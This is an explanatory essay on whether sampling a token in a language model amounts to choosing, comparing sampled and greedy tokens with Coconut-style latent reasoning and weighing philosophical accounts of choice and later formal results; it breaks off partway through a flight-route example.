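# Sampled Tokens as Commitments and Continuous Latent Reasoning: Does Generating Text Involve Choosing?

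## How a sampled token and a continuous thought each carry reasoning forward

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. The network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, a separate procedure picks one, and that token is added to the text the network processes next. Most current models also reason this way, writing out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. Each step becomes input for the steps after it.

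Researchers often describe token selection as a decision. *CoTS* (2026), which proposes a way to soften the selection, calls ordinary reasoning a sequence of "hard token commitments". Naparstek (2026), in *Token Maturation*, describes a selected token as an irreversible decision that conditions everything after it. A system that has to settle on one option and then build on it may be doing something like choosing, or "commitment" may only be a convenient label for a mechanical step. Latent reasoning methods such as Coconut, which researchers at Meta introduced in 2024, are a useful comparison because they leave this step out. The network passes its internal vectors from step to step and selects no token until the answer begins.

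### The ordinary loop

Suppose a prompt asks a model to name either Paris or Rome at random, and then the country the city is in. (Assume for simplicity that each name is a single token.) The network first looks up an embedding for every token of the prompt, that is, a vector of numbers that stands for the token. A stack of layers then transforms these vectors, with each position drawing on the positions before it. The output at the last position is the hidden state $h_t$. A matrix $W$ turns $h_t$ into one score for each entry in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

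$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_t), \qquad \mathrm{softmax}(z)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results sum to 1. If Paris and Rome have equal scores and every other token scores far lower, each city gets a probability of 0.5. If Paris's score is 0.04 higher, the probabilities are 0.51 for Paris and 0.49 for Rome.

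The network's part in the step ends with these probabilities, and the sampler, a short piece of code outside the network, turns them into one token. Simmons (2025), in *Heads or Tails*, writes the sampler as a function that takes the probabilities and a random number $r$ between 0 and 1 and returns a token. One simple version gives Paris the range from 0 to 0.5 and Rome the rest, so $r = 0.31$ yields "Paris" and $r = 0.72$ yields "Rome". When $r$ is treated as an input, the sampler is deterministic, and the randomness comes from whatever produces $r$, usually a pseudo-random number generator.

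The software then appends the selected token to the context, and the network runs again. With "Paris" in the context, "France" gets a probability close to 1.

Going from a hidden state to a token discards a great deal of information. Qwen lists a hidden state of 5,120 numbers and a vocabulary of 248,320 entries for Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Picking one entry conveys at most about 18 bits. The embedding of "Paris" that enters the next step is the same vector whether Paris had a probability of 0.5 or 0.99.

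It would be wrong to conclude that the model has lost all trace of Rome, though. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, compare the loop to a person at a whiteboard whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add one word before each reset. In their notation,

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus \mathcal{M}(S_k),$$

where $S_k$ is the sequence of tokens so far, $\mathcal{M}$ is the model together with its sampler, and $\oplus$ means "append". Only the tokens persist from one cycle to the next. Real systems do store intermediate results in a key-value cache, but this only saves time, since running the network over the same tokens would recreate the contents. So the even split between Paris and Rome is recoverable: it follows from the prompt, and the network can compute it again. The outcome of the draw doesn't follow from the prompt, and unless someone saved the random number,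 the written word "Paris" is the only record of it.

### Sampling and greedy decoding

Sampling draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, while greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Simmons gives the example of a model that should imitate a fair coin but assigns "Heads" a probability of 0.51 and "Tails" 0.49. Greedy decoding produces "Heads" every time, but sampling from the top two tokens produces a nearly fair coin. In a test, the total variation distance from a fair coin (where 0 is a perfect match) was 0.500 for greedy decoding and about 0.011 for sampling. The network was the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from the sampler.

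In practice, samplers also adjust the probabilities before drawing a token. Temperature divides all the scores by a constant before the softmax. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, but at 0.01 Paris's lead of 0.04 becomes a probability of about 0.98, and as the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. *ThinkRouter* (2026) lists three common filters used in addition to temperature: top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens, top-p keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to p, and min-p drops tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. The sampler then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1 and draws a token.

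Sampling is the normal setting for current reasoning models. FriendliAI's *Qwen3.6 Highlights* lists recommended settings of temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95 and top-k 20 for general tasks in Qwen3.6's reasoning mode. One historical reason for avoiding greedy decoding is that it tends to get stuck repeating itself. When Naparstek had the older model GPT-2 continue 20 prompts greedily, 90% of the continuations contained a three-token loop.

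Greedy decoding is deterministic in principle, but users of a hosted model can still get different answers to the same prompt. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. The order depends on how many requests the server is processing together, and therefore on how many other people are using it. If Paris and Rome are almost tied, the difference in rounding could change which one greedy decoding picks. Varying output is therefore weak evidence that the tokens were sampled from the model's probabilities.

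### Why the second word has to depend on the first

With the ordinary loop, the Paris and Rome prompt has two possible results, "Paris, France" and "Rome, Italy", each with probability 0.5. Suppose the system instead draws the city and the country at the same time, independently of each other. Each country still has probability 0.5, so each of the four combinations has probability 0.25, and half of the answers are wrong ("Paris, Italy" or "Rome, France"). Errors become more common as details are added. If the prompt also asks for the river and the language, all four independent draws agree only one time in eight.

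More accurate probabilities wouldn't help here, since 0.5 is already correct for each word by itself. *Parallel Token Prediction for Language Models* (2025) derives the general result that a token drawn without access to the earlier ones comes from a distribution averaged over all the tokens that could have come before it. This limits parallel drawing even for a model of unlimited capacity.

Diffusion language models, which fill in several blank positions at once, produce mismatches of this kind. *Dependency-Aware Revocable Decoding for Efficient Diffusion Large Language Model Inference* (2026) gives "Los Diego" as a typical example. In *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models*, Kawamura, Kawaguchi and Liu (2026) gave such a model a prompt whose answer was either "Harry Potter" or "Star Wars". Filling the two blanks in sequence gave "Harry Potter", but filling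 them independently made "Harry Wars" the most likely answer.

So the selected token gives later steps the outcome of the draw, but it isn't the only thing that could. *Parallel Token Prediction for Language Models* instead gives later positions the random numbers behind the earlier draws. A network that receives $r = 0.31$ can compute that the city is Paris and go on to France without receiving the word as input. Coherence requires later computation to have access to the outcome in some form, which in the ordinary loop is a written token.

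### Coconut's latent mode

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, removed the selection from the reasoning phase. (Coconut stands for "chain of continuous thought".) Their model switches between a language mode, which is the ordinary loop, and a latent mode. A start marker at position $i$ opens the latent mode and an end marker at position $j$ closes it. Between the markers, the last hidden state takes the place of the next token's embedding, so that the network's input at position $t$ is

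$$E_t = [e(x_1), \ldots, e(x_i), h_i, h_{i+1}, \ldots, h_{t-1}] \qquad (i < t < j),$$

where $e(x)$ is the embedding of token $x$. Each $h$ in the list is a "continuous thought". This is possible because a hidden state and an embedding have the same length, although the network needs special training before it can make use of such inputs.

The change is small when written next to the ordinary loop. In the notation of *Tyler* (2026), with $x_t$ now standing for the whole input at step $t$, the two updates are

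$$x_{t+1} = [x_t; \mathrm{emb}(a_t)] \qquad \text{and} \qquad x_{t+1} = [x_t; z_t].$$

On the left, $a_t$ is a token that the sampler drew. On the right, $z_t$ stands for one or more vectors that never passed through the vocabulary. Both lengthen the input that the network processes next.

During the latent phase, the model doesn't use a next-token distribution. Hao and colleagues compute $\mathrm{softmax}(W h_t)$ as a diagnostic, to see which tokens a continuous thought would favour, but no later step depends on the result. The model doesn't choose when the phase ends either. Hao and colleagues considered training a classifier to detect when to stop, but found that a fixed number of latent steps worked about as well and used that instead.

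If the model goes through several latent steps before it answers "Paris" or "Rome", no random number enters during those steps, so running the same prompt a hundred times gives the same vectors each time (rounding aside). The latent steps could favor one city, but they would favor the same city in every run, so they can't carry out the instruction to pick at random. If the cities are still tied when the latent steps end, the sampler breaks the tie at the first written word, and "France" or "Italy" follows as before.

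Hao and colleagues used greedy decoding in all their experiments, including those with written reasoning, so neither Coconut nor chain of thought involved random sampling. Their comparison is therefore evidence about the effect of passing on a token instead of a vector, not about randomness.

Latent reasoning of this kind also differs from "recurrent depth", a technique that attracted attention in September 2026, in which data pass through some of a model's layers several times within a single step. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, recounts an anonymously sourced report that OpenAI's Astra model uses it. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives the example of a four-layer network that goes through its middle two layers three times and so behaves like one with eight layers. The network still emits a token at the end of the step, and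 the next step starts from the text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, didn't deny the recurrence but said that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. On this account, Astra computes more per token but still works from one token to the next.

### Four properties in one phrase

Descriptions of a token as an "irrevocable commitment" run together at least four properties, and the methods above don't share all of them.

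| | Excludes the other options | Random | Discrete | Stays in the context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled token | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Greedy token | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Continuous thought in Coconut | not by construction | no | no | yes |

Staying in the context is what "irrevocable" most naturally suggests. In the ordinary loop nothing deletes "Paris". The model may go on to write "actually, Rome", but this adds tokens and removes none. Continuous thoughts stay too. When Coconut returns to language mode, its input is

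$$E_t = [e(x_1), \ldots, e(x_i), h_i, \ldots, h_{j-1}, e(x_j), \ldots, e(x_t)],$$

with every latent vector still in place. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) writes the same thing for continuous-thought models in general: the probability of each answer token depends on the prompt, on the answer tokens before it and on all the latent steps. If permanence made something a commitment, a continuous thought would qualify as fully as a written word. Permanence alone therefore can't be what separates the two methods.

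Discreteness separates a sampled token from a continuous thought. Randomness doesn't, since greedy decoding involves no more of it than a continuous thought does. If a small disturbance moves the probability of "Paris" from 0.53 to 0.51, greedy decoding still outputs "Paris", and the disturbance doesn't reach the next step through that token. A continuous thought passes the disturbance on. Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, treat this resetting as a form of error correction. However, the resetting is a matter of precision, and a thermostat that rounds to whole degrees does it too.

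Exclusion is the more promising candidate. Writing "Paris" rules out "Rome" at that position, however probable "Rome" was, while Coconut's mechanism doesn't force a hidden state to favour either city. The table entry for Coconut is "not by construction" rather than "no" because a hidden state can still favour a single option, and how often trained models keep several open is an empirical question. Tokens also differ in how much they exclude. "San" leaves both San Diego and San Jose possible, and Hao and colleagues note that most tokens in a written chain of reasoning serve fluency and contribute little to the reasoning.

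"Commitment" also has two senses. A causal commitment is a selected option that excludes its rivals and that later computation depends on. The token "Paris" is one, whether it was sampled or chosen by greedy decoding, and a hidden state that had settled on Paris would arguably be one too. A normative commitment is one that an agent accepts as its own and that others can hold the agent to. Someone who answers "Paris" and then gives the country as Italy has made a mistake and has a reason to correct it. The loop described here guarantees that "Italy" is improbable after "Paris", but not that the model has made a normative commitment.

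## Arguments over whether selecting a token is choosing

Philosophers and decision theorists had several accounts of choice long before language models existed, and those accounts differ on whether sampling the token "Paris" counts as choosing. That depends largely on whether the word is a step in the model's reasoning ("let's go with Paris"), the answer that a user reads, or part of a command that books a flight, though the sampler works the same way in each case.

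### What counts as a choice

Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, describes people as planning creatures. They settle in advance what they will do, sometimes between equally attractive options, and the plan then guides and coordinates their later conduct. Intentions differ from desires in this way. A person can want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, knowing that there is only time for one. Intending to do both would be irrational, because intentions are only useful for coordination if the person could carry out all of them together. *Rational Planning Agency*, a later article in the same tradition, adds that a plan requires a person to work out how to carry it out and rules out options that conflict with it. Someone who has decided to go to Paris needs to find a flight there and no longer has reason to consider flights to Rome.

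A token in a chain of thought does much of this. "Let's go with Paris" leaves the details open, raises a further question (which country?) and makes "Italy" an unlikely answer to it. The final answer fits less well, since a model that writes "Paris" for the user is carrying out a plan rather than still making one.

Even for the reasoning step, though, the fit is incomplete. Bratman's planner is open to criticism for holding inconsistent intentions, whereas "Italy" is only improbable. A plan also has an owner. If a user had typed "let's go with Paris" into the model's turn, the network would compute exactly the same probabilities for the next token, because its input would be the same. A person who finds a stranger's plan in their diary can ignore it. (Whether models can tell their own text from a stranger's is an empirical matter, and the evidence comes later.)

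Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser drew a different distinction in their 1977 paper "Picking and Choosing". Sunstein's *Picking vs. Choosing* quotes their definition, under which people choose when taking one option is "determined by the differences in one's preferences over them". If the preferences are symmetrical, people can only pick. Ullmann-Margalit gives the example of a guest who may take one candy from a bowl of identical ones and would rather have one than none. She cites Leibniz, who held that "in things which are absolutely indifferent there can be no choice". Pettigrew, reviewing *Normal Rationality*, a collection of Ullmann-Margalit's essays, notes that such ties are common even though identical objects are rare. Often the differences between two options are unknown or don't matter. Paris and Rome differ in many ways, for example, but none of those differences is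 relevant to an instruction to name one of the two at random.

So when the two cities have equal probability, "Paris" is at best a pick. *The Concept of Picking* describes the picker as falling back on a causal process unrelated to reasons, and a random number is certainly that. (The article distinguishes picking from a formal lottery such as a coin toss, however, and the sampler looks more like the lottery.)

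Sampling is harder to classify when the odds are unequal. Suppose the model gives Paris 0.7 and Rome 0.3, and sampling produces "Rome" in three runs out of ten. If the probabilities express preferences, "Rome" goes against them, so the model hasn't chosen it. The model hasn't picked "Rome" either, since the options weren't tied. But the probabilities may not express preferences. A network that learned to imitate people might give Rome 0.3 simply because three writers in ten would name it. Experiments described later test whether models' outputs match what they otherwise appear to prefer.

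Decision analysis, a field that helps organizations make large decisions under uncertainty, offers a more practical definition. Ronald Howard's "The Foundations of Decision Analysis" (1968), reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984), defines a decision as an irreversible allocation of resources. Howard suggests that time may be the least reversible resource.

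By that standard, every token is a decision, because the time spent computing it can't be recovered. The same is true of every latent step in Coconut, and of boiling a kettle. Powell (2026) reports in *What is a decision?* that Howard's 2015 textbook added the requirement that a decision be a choice between two or more alternatives that involves such an allocation. This excludes boiling a kettle, but we can't use it to determine whether selecting a token is a choice, because the definition already contains the word "choice".

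Irrevocability still helps distinguish the roles a token can play. Powell explains that Howard wanted to exclude people who are only thinking about a choice. By that standard, the reasoning step "let's go with Paris" looks like thinking, and the command that pays for a flight looks like a decision. Bratman's account, by contrast, fits the reasoning step better than the final answer. Powell objects that Howard's wording excludes all planning, including a route from Google Maps that the driver may later abandon. Powell's own list of decision types is much broader. It includes labeling, and one of his examples is a language model that identifies the most likely next token.

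### An argument from the structure of the loop

Someone who thinks that selecting a token is choosing doesn't need to settle which of these accounts is right. They can argue from what happens in the ordinary loop:

1. Before the draw, more than one token could have come next.
2. The model selected one of them.
3. The selection ruled out the others at that position.
4. Every later step has to build on the selected token.
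5. Anything that selects one of several open options, rules out the rest and builds on the result has made a choice.
6. So a model that samples a token makes a choice.

Premises 3 and 4 are safe if they're read modestly, since the model can retract "Paris" but can't remove it from its input.

Premise 5 is false as it stands, because a lottery drum meets every condition and nobody thinks the drum chooses a ball. Suppose it holds 49 numbered balls, any of which could come out first. If ball 17 comes out, no other ball can be first, and the second draw has to come from the remaining 48.

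The natural way to repair the argument is to require that the selection respond to reasons. If the prompt mentions that the traveler wants to see the Louvre, a competent model assigns a higher probability to "Paris". No fact about the traveler changes the odds in a lottery drum. I think this is the strongest argument that selecting a token resembles choosing, and it rests mostly on the probabilities and very little on the draw.

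Critics attack the argument at different points. Those who see the network as a pure predictor reject premise 2, because a separate procedure selects the token. Those who think a choice requires options that are open in a strong sense reject premise 1 for greedy decoding, because the context already fixes the token. Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser's distinction between picking and choosing counts against premise 5, because selections between tied tokens meet all its conditions but are only picks. Bratman's account requires more than premise 4 provides, because later steps would have to treat the matter as settled, not merely receive the token as input. Keshet, whose argument comes next, rejects premise 5 and would reject the repaired version too.

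### Keshet's argument from commitment

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, starts from intentionality, a mental state's property of being about something. Intentionality is intrinsic if the state means something to the subject who has it, and derived if outside interpreters supply the meaning. Someone who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't one is mistaken, whereas a thermometer that shows 22°C in a freezing room is malfunctioning. The thermometer's reading is about temperature only because people use it that way.

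The argument then has five steps:

1. Only an agent that can bear commitments can be morally responsible.
2. To bear commitments, an agent needs intrinsic intentionality. It also has to be able to take its actions as its own and answer for them, which Keshet calls "self-attributed action".
3. An agent of this kind has free will, in the sense that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformer-based systems (the type of network behind most language models) have no intrinsic intentionality and can't take their actions as their own, so they don't have this kind of free will.
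5. It is therefore a mistake to hold these systems morally responsible.

For the first premise, Keshet contrasts a person who deliberately deceives someone with a person who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. Only the deceiver's act expresses a commitment, and only the deceiver can be blamed. The example for the second premise is a promise, which is a commitment in the normative sense. The person who made it understands what they are committed to, can tell whether they have kept it, and can acknowledge or repudiate it. For the third premise, Keshet ties freedom to acting for reasons and owning the action, so a fully determined person could be free.

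Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise. Keshet draws on John Searle's argument that manipulating symbols by rules isn't enough for understanding, and on Stevan Harnad's "symbol grounding problem", which is that symbols defined only by other symbols have no meaning of their own. Keshet argues that the problem remains for models that also process images or sound, because text still dominates what they generate, and that these models have no unified perspective from which to endorse or disavow an output.

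Keshet argues that the randomness in sampling introduces indeterminacy but not authorship, even though getting different outputs from the same prompt may look like choice among alternatives. Reasoning models don't change his view. A system may write several solutions and keep the most frequent answer, but he argues that counting answers isn't the same as weighing them as competing reasons.

Keshet's appendix answers four objections:

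- Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" attributes beliefs and desires to a system when doing so predicts its behavior well. Keshet replies that a useful prediction method doesn't show that the beliefs mean anything to the system.
- Functionalists identify mental states by their causal roles, whatever the system is made of. Keshet replies that equivalent input-output behavior doesn't establish meaning or ownership.
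- Compatibilists hold that a determined action can be free if it responds to reasons. Keshet accepts this and denies that models respond to reasons.
- Models produce sophisticated moral arguments. Keshet replies that a model may assert in one context that people ought to keep promises and justify breaking them in another, with no capacity to reconcile the two.

The claim about randomness and authorship seems right to me, and the lottery drum example illustrates it. But it only refutes the view that randomness turns selection into choice. The repaired argument relies on how the probabilities shift with the reasons in the prompt. To answer that, Keshet needs the claim that models respond to statistical correlations and never to reasons as reasons.

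The reply to functionalism doesn't establish this, because it is about input-output behavior. Functionalists care about causal roles inside the system, as Keshet's statement of the objection makes clear. The example of the promises is also weaker than it looks. People defend incompatible positions on different days too, and a model that has both of its statements in context can write an attempt to reconcile them. Keshet could say that such an attempt is more pattern generation, but that argument would not depend on the inconsistency.

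Another problem is that the title is about choosing, while the conclusion is about moral responsibility. A toddler who takes the apple and leaves the pear has made a choice, but nobody holds toddlers morally responsible in Keshet's sense. So even if all five steps are correct, they don't settle whether a model chooses in the way a toddler does.

### Sampling during training

Keshet supports the fourth premise partly by claiming that sampling plays no part in training and happens only when the finished model is in use. Keshet's description of training is accurate for pretraining, the first and longest stage. In pretraining, the network predicts each token of a human-written text from the real tokens before it, and its own predictions are never used as inputs, a procedure called teacher forcing.

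Reinforcement learning works differently, and developers rely on it to turn pretrained networks into reasoning models. In a typical version, the model samples several complete answers to a problem, and a checker or a second model scores each one. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in answers that scored above a baseline and lowers it for tokens in answers that scored below. In its simplest form, the update follows

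$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[(R - b)\sum_t \nabla \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big],$$

where $J$ is the expected reward, $R$ is the reward for an answer, $b$ is the baseline and the tokens $x_t$ are ones that the model's own sampler drew.

For example, suppose the prompt asks whether Paris or Rome hosted the 1900 Olympics, and the model gives each city a probability of 0.5. The sampler draws "Paris", which is correct and earns a reward of 1 against a baseline of 0.5. If training adjusted the two scores directly with a step size of 0.4, Paris's score would rise by $0.4 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.1$ and Rome's would fall by 0.1. The next time the question came up, Paris would have a probability of about 0.55. (Real training changes the network's weights, which changes the scores indirectly.)

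So Keshet's claim is false for models trained this way. Reinforcement learning trains the model on tokens it has sampled, and a solution it never samples can't earn a reward. The error also affects the related claim that the network learns without generating anything itself or correcting itself over time. After reinforcement learning, a high probability for "Paris" may mean that writing "Paris" earned a reward, rather than that people usually write "Paris" here.

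This brings the probabilities closer to preferences, which helps the repaired argument. A chess program that improved by playing against itself makes a move because similar moves led to wins, and people find it natural to say that it chose the move. But the reward comes from outside, and nothing in the update guarantees that "Paris" means anything to the system. Keshet could delete the sentence about training and still support the fourth premise with Searle, Harnad and the missing first-person perspective. I expect most readers who accepted the premise for those reasons would still accept it.

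### Where the model ends

Critics who reject premise 2 have a simpler objection than Keshet's. They argue that the network only computes probabilities, and something else selects the token. On this view, the network resembles a forecaster, who doesn't choose the weather by giving a 50% chance of rain. If the sampler had drawn a different number, the network's computation up to that point would have been the same.

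A defender can reply that the agent is the whole system. Simmons defines a language model as a probability distribution paired with a sampling function, and by that definition the model does select a token. Ordinary talk about people is similar. If random noise in a few neurons tips someone toward tea, that person, not the noise, ordered the tea.

However, an operator can swap the sampler, change its temperature or replace it with greedy decoding without touching the network, whereas a person's neurons can't be separated in this way. Even if the sampler counts as part of the model, the random numbers are external inputs in Simmons's causal model, just like the prompt. When Paris and Rome are tied, an external input therefore still determines which one is selected. Powell defines a decision as information that the agent controls, as opposed to information from an outside source, and the random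 number looks like the second kind.

The claim that the network selects nothing is also too strong. Singling out one token in Qwen3.6-27B's vocabulary takes about 18 bits if every token starts out equally likely, which is a somewhat arbitrary baseline. A network that leaves only Paris and Rome in contention, at 0.5 each, has supplied about 17 of those bits, and the draw supplies the last one. If the network gives "France" 0.99 and a single rival 0.01, the draw contributes about 0.08 bits on average. For most tokens in a fluent text, the network has excluded nearly all the alternatives before the sampler runs. The objection is strongest when the leading tokens have similar probabilities, and those cases also look most like choices.

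Perhaps the system delegates those close calls. Shao (2025), in *Random Decisions as Rational Decisions*, describes random decision-making as handing the final selection to a random device, such as a coin. A couple who toss a coin to choose a holiday have still decided to let the coin settle it, and they had to decide beforehand that heads means Paris. They could make that assignment with another toss, but that toss would need its own assignment, so at some stage somebody has to pick.

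In a language model, a developer or user usually turns sampling on and sets the temperature, and the order of the vocabulary in the code determines which random numbers yield "Paris". The network contributes the probabilities. This is a real contribution, comparable to that of a rock-paper-scissors player who decides to play each move a third of the time, but the player also decides to roll a die to pick the move.

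An example from Bratman supports the defender here. An ambidextrous player plays two video games at once, trying to hit a target in each. The player knows the games are linked so that hitting both targets is impossible. Trying for both still makes sense, because each is difficult to hit and hitting either one brings a reward. Bratman argues that if the player hits target 1, the player does so intentionally, but without having intended to hit target 1 in particular. An intention to hit target 1 would have to come with an equal intention to hit target 2, and the two would be inconsistent. On Bratman's account, someone who does a thing intentionally must intend something, but not necessarily that thing.

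By analogy, a system that aimed to name a city could produce "Paris" intentionally without ever having settled on Paris. The analogy is imperfect because the player's hit depended on skill. Naming a suitable city also depends on something like skill, but getting Paris instead of Rome is pure luck.

### Greedy decoding and fixed rules

Greedy decoding is a problem for both sides. It produces a token that excludes the alternatives and conditions everything afterward, but it does so without a random draw. If choice required randomness, an operator could stop a model from choosing by setting the temperature to zero and let it choose again by adding a random number generator, which would be a strange power to have over an agent. Even ordinary sampling is usually deterministic once the seed, the starting value of the pseudo-random generator, is fixed. With the same seed, software and rounding,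 the tie between Paris and Rome is broken the same way every time.

The opposite conclusion, that greedy decoding is closer to choice than sampling is, is better supported. The token depends entirely on the network's scores, with no outside number affecting the result. The objection about the sampler is also much weaker, because the sampler now only identifies the largest score. But premise 1 is in question, since only one token could have come next, given the context. A compatibilist can answer that "Rome" was open in the sense that it would have been selected if the reasons in the prompt had favored it, and Keshet's account of freedom requires no more openness than that. However, a thermostat would also have behaved differently in a colder room, so this sense of openness can't be sufficient for choice.

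Fixed rules also make preferences hard to infer from behavior. Pettigrew describes a shopper who always takes the left-hand can of soup. The shopper has no preference among the cans, which are equally good, and follows this rule to avoid dithering. Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser call adopting such a rule a second-order decision, and they conclude that a consistent pattern of selection often doesn't reveal a preference. Similarly, an observer who saw Simmons's coin-flipping model output only "Heads" under greedy decoding might infer a strong preference, though the gap in probability is just 0.02.

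The shopper's rule differs from greedy decoding in two ways. It selects a can by position, which has nothing to do with the soup, whereas greedy decoding selects the token the network scores highest and so can track reasons where there are any. The shopper also adopted the rule, while a developer or user imposed greedy decoding on the model. If choosing in cases of indifference happens in the second-order decision to adopt a rule, then someone other than the model has again done the choosing.

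### When an output becomes an action

Another argument that selecting a token is like choosing doesn't depend on random sampling. It uses an idea from predictive processing, a theory that brains constantly predict their sensory input and act to make the input match their predictions. A system that only predicts doesn't affect the world, but once its outputs change what it will observe next, they function as actions, even if nobody designed them to.

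A language model in the ordinary loop meets this condition at every token, since each output is part of the next input. Like animals, models also act on a world that then acts on them, so they don't meet the condition only by writing directly into their own input. When a model outputs "What's your budget?", a person answers, and when it runs a search, it gets a page of results it didn't write.

On this view, the forecaster comparison fails because a weather forecast doesn't cause rain, whereas if the sampler draws "Paris" from the network's forecast, the rest of the text is about Paris. During pretraining, the network is never exposed to the consequences of its own outputs, so it can't learn that they have any. Reinforcement learning on sampled answers does expose it to those consequences, at least up to the end of the answer.

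However, feedback also occurs in systems that don't act. A microphone held too close to a loudspeaker picks up its own amplified signal, which produces a howl. On most accounts, an action differs from a howl because the system produces the output for its expected effects. Feedback makes that possible but doesn't show that it happens. The feedback criterion also can't explain what would be special about a selected token. A continuous thought in Coconut shapes later inputs too, so if feedback is enough for action, Coconut acts at every latent step.

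### The latent phase as a test case

Suppose a Coconut-style model goes through six latent steps and then writes "Paris". If selecting a token is what makes a choice, the latent steps are deliberation, and the model chooses only when it writes the word. This view is somewhat appealing because people can think about a holiday for weeks without choosing one, and Howard wanted his definition to exclude such thinking. Until the word appears, Coconut's mechanism doesn't force the model to rule out any alternatives.

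In one run, the hidden state might favor Paris and Rome equally through all six steps, so that the final selection settles the question. In another run, with a different prompt, it might favor Paris so strongly by the third step that no later step could bring Rome back. Writing "Paris" would then be more like announcing a decision than making one, so placing the choice at the written token seems to fit only the first run.

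The rival view is that continuous dynamics can settle on an option without any discrete selection. Neuroscientists often model simple decisions in this way. Groups of neurons gather evidence for different options and suppress one another until one group dominates. A minimal equation with this behavior is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x - x^3.$$

Let $x$ near 1 stand for Paris and $x$ near −1 for Rome. If $x$ starts at 0.01, a slight lean toward Paris, it reaches 0.20 at time 3, 0.83 at time 5 and 0.97 at time 6. It changes smoothly throughout, and no moment stands out as the selection. But a push of −0.02 at the start would have sent the system to Rome, while a push ten times as large at time 6 only delays its arrival at Paris. The late state excludes Rome and resists disturbance, so it meets most of the requirements for commitment in the causal sense.

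The equation shows only that a continuous process can behave like this. Whether Coconut's hidden states do is an empirical question for a later section. The possibility is enough to show that choosing does not require discrete tokens, because premises 2 and 3 need a selection that excludes the alternatives, and a settled hidden state can provide one. Bratman's account may also fit latent settling better than it first appears to, because it characterizes intentions by what they do in a person's planning. A hidden state that closed a question, steered the later steps and filtered out conflicting options would play part of that role without being put into words.

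The equation also bears on picking, because if $x$ starts at exactly 0, it stays there forever, like Buridan's ass, the donkey in the old philosophical example that starves between two equal piles of hay. In practice, rounding or some irrelevant detail of the prompt would move $x$ off 0, and always in the same direction under the same conditions, like the shopper's habit of taking the left-hand can. A deterministic latent phase could therefore settle a question where the reasons differ, but in a real tie it can only leave the question unresolved or follow a fixed bias.

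Keshet's remarks about randomness and authorship don't apply to a latent phase, because it has no sampling to mistake for choice. The remarks about meaning and ownership still apply, since a vector that settles on Paris is no more obviously about Paris than the written word is. If anything, a hidden state is less suited than a written word to being a normative commitment, because a promise needs someone to hear it, even though a person can decide something silently, and nobody can hold a model to a vector they haven't read.

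## What formal results say about discrete steps and continuous ones

Since 2025, computer scientists have proved several theorems about what a network gains or loses when it passes on a vector instead of a selected token. These theorems make it possible to separate the effect of narrowing the options to one from the effect of introducing randomness. That makes them relevant to the dispute, although none of them is about choice itself.

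### Capacity and new information

A token from a vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$ conveys at most $\log_2|\mathcal{V}|$ bits, which is the source of the 18 bits for Qwen3.6-27B. Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, extend this limit to a whole chain and set a limit for latent reasoning beside it:

$$H(C \mid x) \le N \log_2 |\mathcal{V}|, \qquad H(\tilde{L} \mid x) \le T g d B.$$

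Here $H$ is entropy in bits, $x$ is the prompt and $C$ is a written chain of $N$ tokens. $\tilde{L}$ is a latent chain of $T$ steps, each with $g$ vectors of $d$ dimensions, and each dimension holds $B$ reliable bits. With only one reliable bit per dimension, a vector of Qwen's size can hold 5,120 bits, as much as 286 tokens could carry at their maximum. Real tokens carry less than their maximum because language is predictable. Vectors may also carry far less than theirs, and Chen and colleagues warn that noise or spurious correlations may take up some of the capacity.

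Both limits are conditional on the prompt. $H(\tilde{L} \mid x)$ measures how much someone who already has the prompt and the network could still learn from seeing the latent chain. Coconut's latent phase involves no random draws, so it is a fixed function of the prompt and its conditional entropy is zero. The same is true of a chain written with greedy decoding. A vector's large capacity is still useful for carrying forward results that the network has already computed.

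Sampling does add something. A draw between tokens with probabilities $p_i$ contributes $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$ bits on average, which is 1 bit for an even split and 0.97 bits for a split of 0.6 and 0.4. So a sampled token passes on much less of the network's work than a vector could, but it also tells later steps something that no amount of computation on the prompt would have revealed. (Some latent methods put randomness back in. *Multiplex Thinking* (2026), for example, samples three tokens at each step and merges them.)

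### One branch per run, or both in one vector

Suppose a prompt lists six one-way flights: London to Paris, London to Rome, Paris to Oslo, Rome to Cairo, Cairo to Lima and Tokyo to Oslo. The question is whether a traveler starting in London can reach Lima or Tokyo. A model that reasons in writing has to name a first stop. Suppose it gives Paris a probability of 0.6 and Rome 0.4.

Greedy decoding picks "Paris" in every run and reaches a dead end in Oslo, so the model has to detect the dead end and backtrack. Sampling picks "Rome" with probability 0.4. Each run still follows one branch at a time, but the probability that at least one of three independent runs starts with Rome is $1 - 0.6^3 \approx 0.78$.

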